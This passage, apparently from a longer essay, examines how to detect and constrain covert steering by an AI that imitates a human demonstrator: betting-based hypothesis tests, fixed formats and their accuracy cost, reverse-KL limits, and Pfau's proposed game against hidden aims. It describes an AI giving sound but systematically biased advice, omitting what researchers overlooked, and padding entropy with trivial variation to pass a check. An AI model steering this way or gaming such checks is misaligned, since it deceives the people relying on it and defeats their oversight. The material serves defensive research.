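Chen and Wang (2024), in *Online Detection of LLM-Generated Texts via Sequential Hypothesis Testing by Betting*, proposed a better method. The tester starts with a notional dollar and bets on the difference between each new text's score and that of a randomly chosen human text. If the scores differ consistently, the winnings grow. A limit of $1,000 corresponds to the likelihood ratio of 1,000 to 1. If the source has the same average score as the human texts, the chance of ever reaching the limit is at most one in 1,000, however long the test runs.

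This method needs a collection of human texts and a useful score, but no exact probabilities. An auditor could score the warmth of the imitator's letters for women and compare the scores with those of letters the professor herself wrote for women. The auditor still has to choose what to score, and a test of warmth would miss a tendency to leave out women's publications. Chen and Wang also prove a limit on the average time to detection, and this limit rises steeply as the gap between the average scores shrinks.

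### Giving the demonstrator fewer options

Detection is slow and uncertain when the lean is slight, so it makes sense to reduce the room for steering in advance. An organisation could, for example, give the demonstrator, and therefore the imitator, fewer acceptable options by introducing a fixed format, a checklist or a canonical answer to each common question. This reduces influence if it reduces the spread of outcomes. It also makes departures easier to see, because anything other than the canonical answer is immediately suspicious.

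Requiring a fixed format can lower the quality of a language model's answers. In *The Format Tax*, Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) asked ten models to answer in one of four formats, including JSON, which arranges data in labelled fields. On mathematics, science and logic problems, all six open-weight models became less accurate on average, by 0.9 to 6.6 percentage points when software did not enforce the format. Three of the four commercial models lost little or no accuracy.

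Five of the models also wrote worse when they had to use LaTeX, a typesetting language. Another model rated their work 5 to 16 points lower, and removing the LaTeX commands before rating the text made little difference, so the commands themselves didn't cause most of the drop.

Most of the loss in accuracy came from asking for a format rather than from software that enforced it. Lee and colleagues recovered most of the lost accuracy, but only some of the lost writing quality, by letting the models answer freely and then convert their answers to the format in a second step. This was significantly more accurate than answering directly in the format in 42 of 72 comparisons and significantly less accurate in two.

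The loss in performance also depends on how much a format demands and how close a model is to its limits. Fan (2026), in *Capacity, Not Format*, gave models 100 hard mathematics problems and a detailed JSON form with fields for the known values, the approach and a check of each step. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 88.7% with the form and 89.3% without it. With the form, Claude Haiku 4.5 fell from 88.7% to 52.5%, largely because it ran out of tokens before finishing its answers. Haiku 4.5 showed no loss in the other study, which used simpler formats. On harder competition problems, Claude Opus 4.7 dropped from 96.2% to 91.0%, or seven fewer correct answers out of 133.

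Strong models can therefore often follow a fixed format with little loss of quality. But these formats restrict presentation rather than content, so they don't necessarily limit steering. An AI imitating an adviser can still recommend either fund when it has to put its recommendation in a labelled field. Letting a model answer freely before it fills in the form restores quality, but still doesn't restrict the content of the answer.

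A restriction limits influence only if it covers the choices that affect the outcome. Requiring one standard warning about past returns would remove up to 6.9 nats of entropy from the adviser's letters, but perhaps no influence. A rule that decided which fund suits each client would remove only 0.69 nats, but would eliminate the imitator's room to lean within its budget. The rule would also stop the adviser from using her judgement about unusual clients, a kind of loss that neither study measured. Whoever wrote the rule would gain the influence the imitator had lost, although a written rule is much easier to inspect than a million letters.

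### Keeping the choices varied

The alternative is to leave all the options open and require the imitator to keep its choices as varied as the demonstrator's. Suppose the demonstrator chooses among N options with equal probability, so that p(a) = 1/N for each. Then

KL(q ‖ p) = Σ q(a) ln q(a) + ln N = ln N − H(q),

where H(q) is the imitator's entropy. The demonstrator's entropy is ln N, so the divergence is exactly the variety that the imitator has lost.

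For example, a professor might praise a student with one of four equally likely phrases, so her choice has an entropy of 1.39 nats. If her imitator uses one phrase 40% of the time and the others 20% each, its entropy is 1.33 nats and its reverse KL is 0.05 nats. If it always used the same phrase, its reverse KL would be 1.39 nats. With reverse KL limited to 0.01 nats, the imitator would have to keep more than 99% of her entropy (own arithmetic).

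The equation holds only if the options are equally likely. If the adviser recommends the cautious fund in 90% of her letters and her imitator recommends the riskier fund in 90%, their recommendations have the same entropy, but the reverse KL is 1.76 nats (own arithmetic). In general, the imitator has to match the demonstrator's probabilities, not just the amount of variety.

*Unexploitable search*, a May 2025 post by Jacob Pfau, examines how to use variety as a safeguard. It considers tasks with many correct solutions, where an AI could give sound answers that together serve a hidden aim. For example, when researchers ask which experiments to run, the AI might give reasonable advice every time but systematically fail to mention what they have overlooked. This would be covert in the first sense. If the AI sampled each solution with probability proportional to its quality, a hidden aim could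 not influence its choice among equally good ones.

The post itself objects to simply rewarding entropy, because a model that is still short of the ideal can increase its entropy by varying trivial things, such as variable names in a program. Suppose a programmer tosses a coin to choose between two equally good designs and always calls a certain variable "i". Her imitator always uses the design that serves a hidden aim, but tosses a coin to decide whether to call the variable "i" or "j". Both have an entropy of 0.69 nats (own arithmetic), so the imitator would satisfy a rule that only required equal entropy.

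A limit on reverse KL from the programmer would not have this loophole. By the chain rule, extra variety in the names can't make up for lost variety in the designs. Here the extra variety makes the divergence infinite, because the programmer never uses "j".

One commenter on the post preferred an approach in which a person takes over at some point in an AI's answer and continues it. A second model would learn to imitate these continuations, and training would penalise the AI for diverging from that model. Pfau replied that this requires capable people during training and could limit the AI to human ability. The approach also allows any steering that fits within the divergence budget.

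The post proposes a game between two models, Alice and Bob. Bob secretly chooses a test that labels some answers as bad, and Alice then writes an answer. If the test labels her answer as bad, Bob wins if he can write one of similar quality that passes. Alice can't know which test Bob has chosen, so she has to vary her answers in every way a test might cover. Bob can choose only tests that a short prompt can describe. No short prompt can describe an arbitrary renaming of variables, so Alice gains nothing by varying the names.

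The same commenter objected that Bob could choose a test that labels good answers as bad, which would push even a well-behaved Alice into giving harmful answers half the time. Pfau replied that a policy of always giving good answers already has close to the maximum variety, so the game would hardly change it. The post presents no experiments and says it is unclear how well the game works when the players have limited computing power.

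Requiring variety also assumes that a model can produce it on demand. In *Do Language Models Mix?*, the economist Joshua Foster (2026) told six models to choose between two letters with stated probabilities ranging from 1% to 99%. None did so reliably without help, and showing the models their previous choices didn't solve the problem.

Foster also had the models play a game in which the best strategy in one role is to pick each of two actions half the time. In one version, Gemma 4 chose whichever action was listed first in all 1,440 replies. It picked each action half the time overall, but only because Foster had varied the order of the list. An auditor who looked only at the totals would have concluded that the model was choosing at random, just as the reference letters seem to match until someone sorts them by gender.

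The models followed the stated probabilities much more closely when they could request random numbers from an external tool. A developer could go further by having the model list the acceptable options and ordinary software pick one according to the demonstrator's probabilities. This would prevent the model from favouring one of the listed options, but the model could still steer by deciding which options to list.
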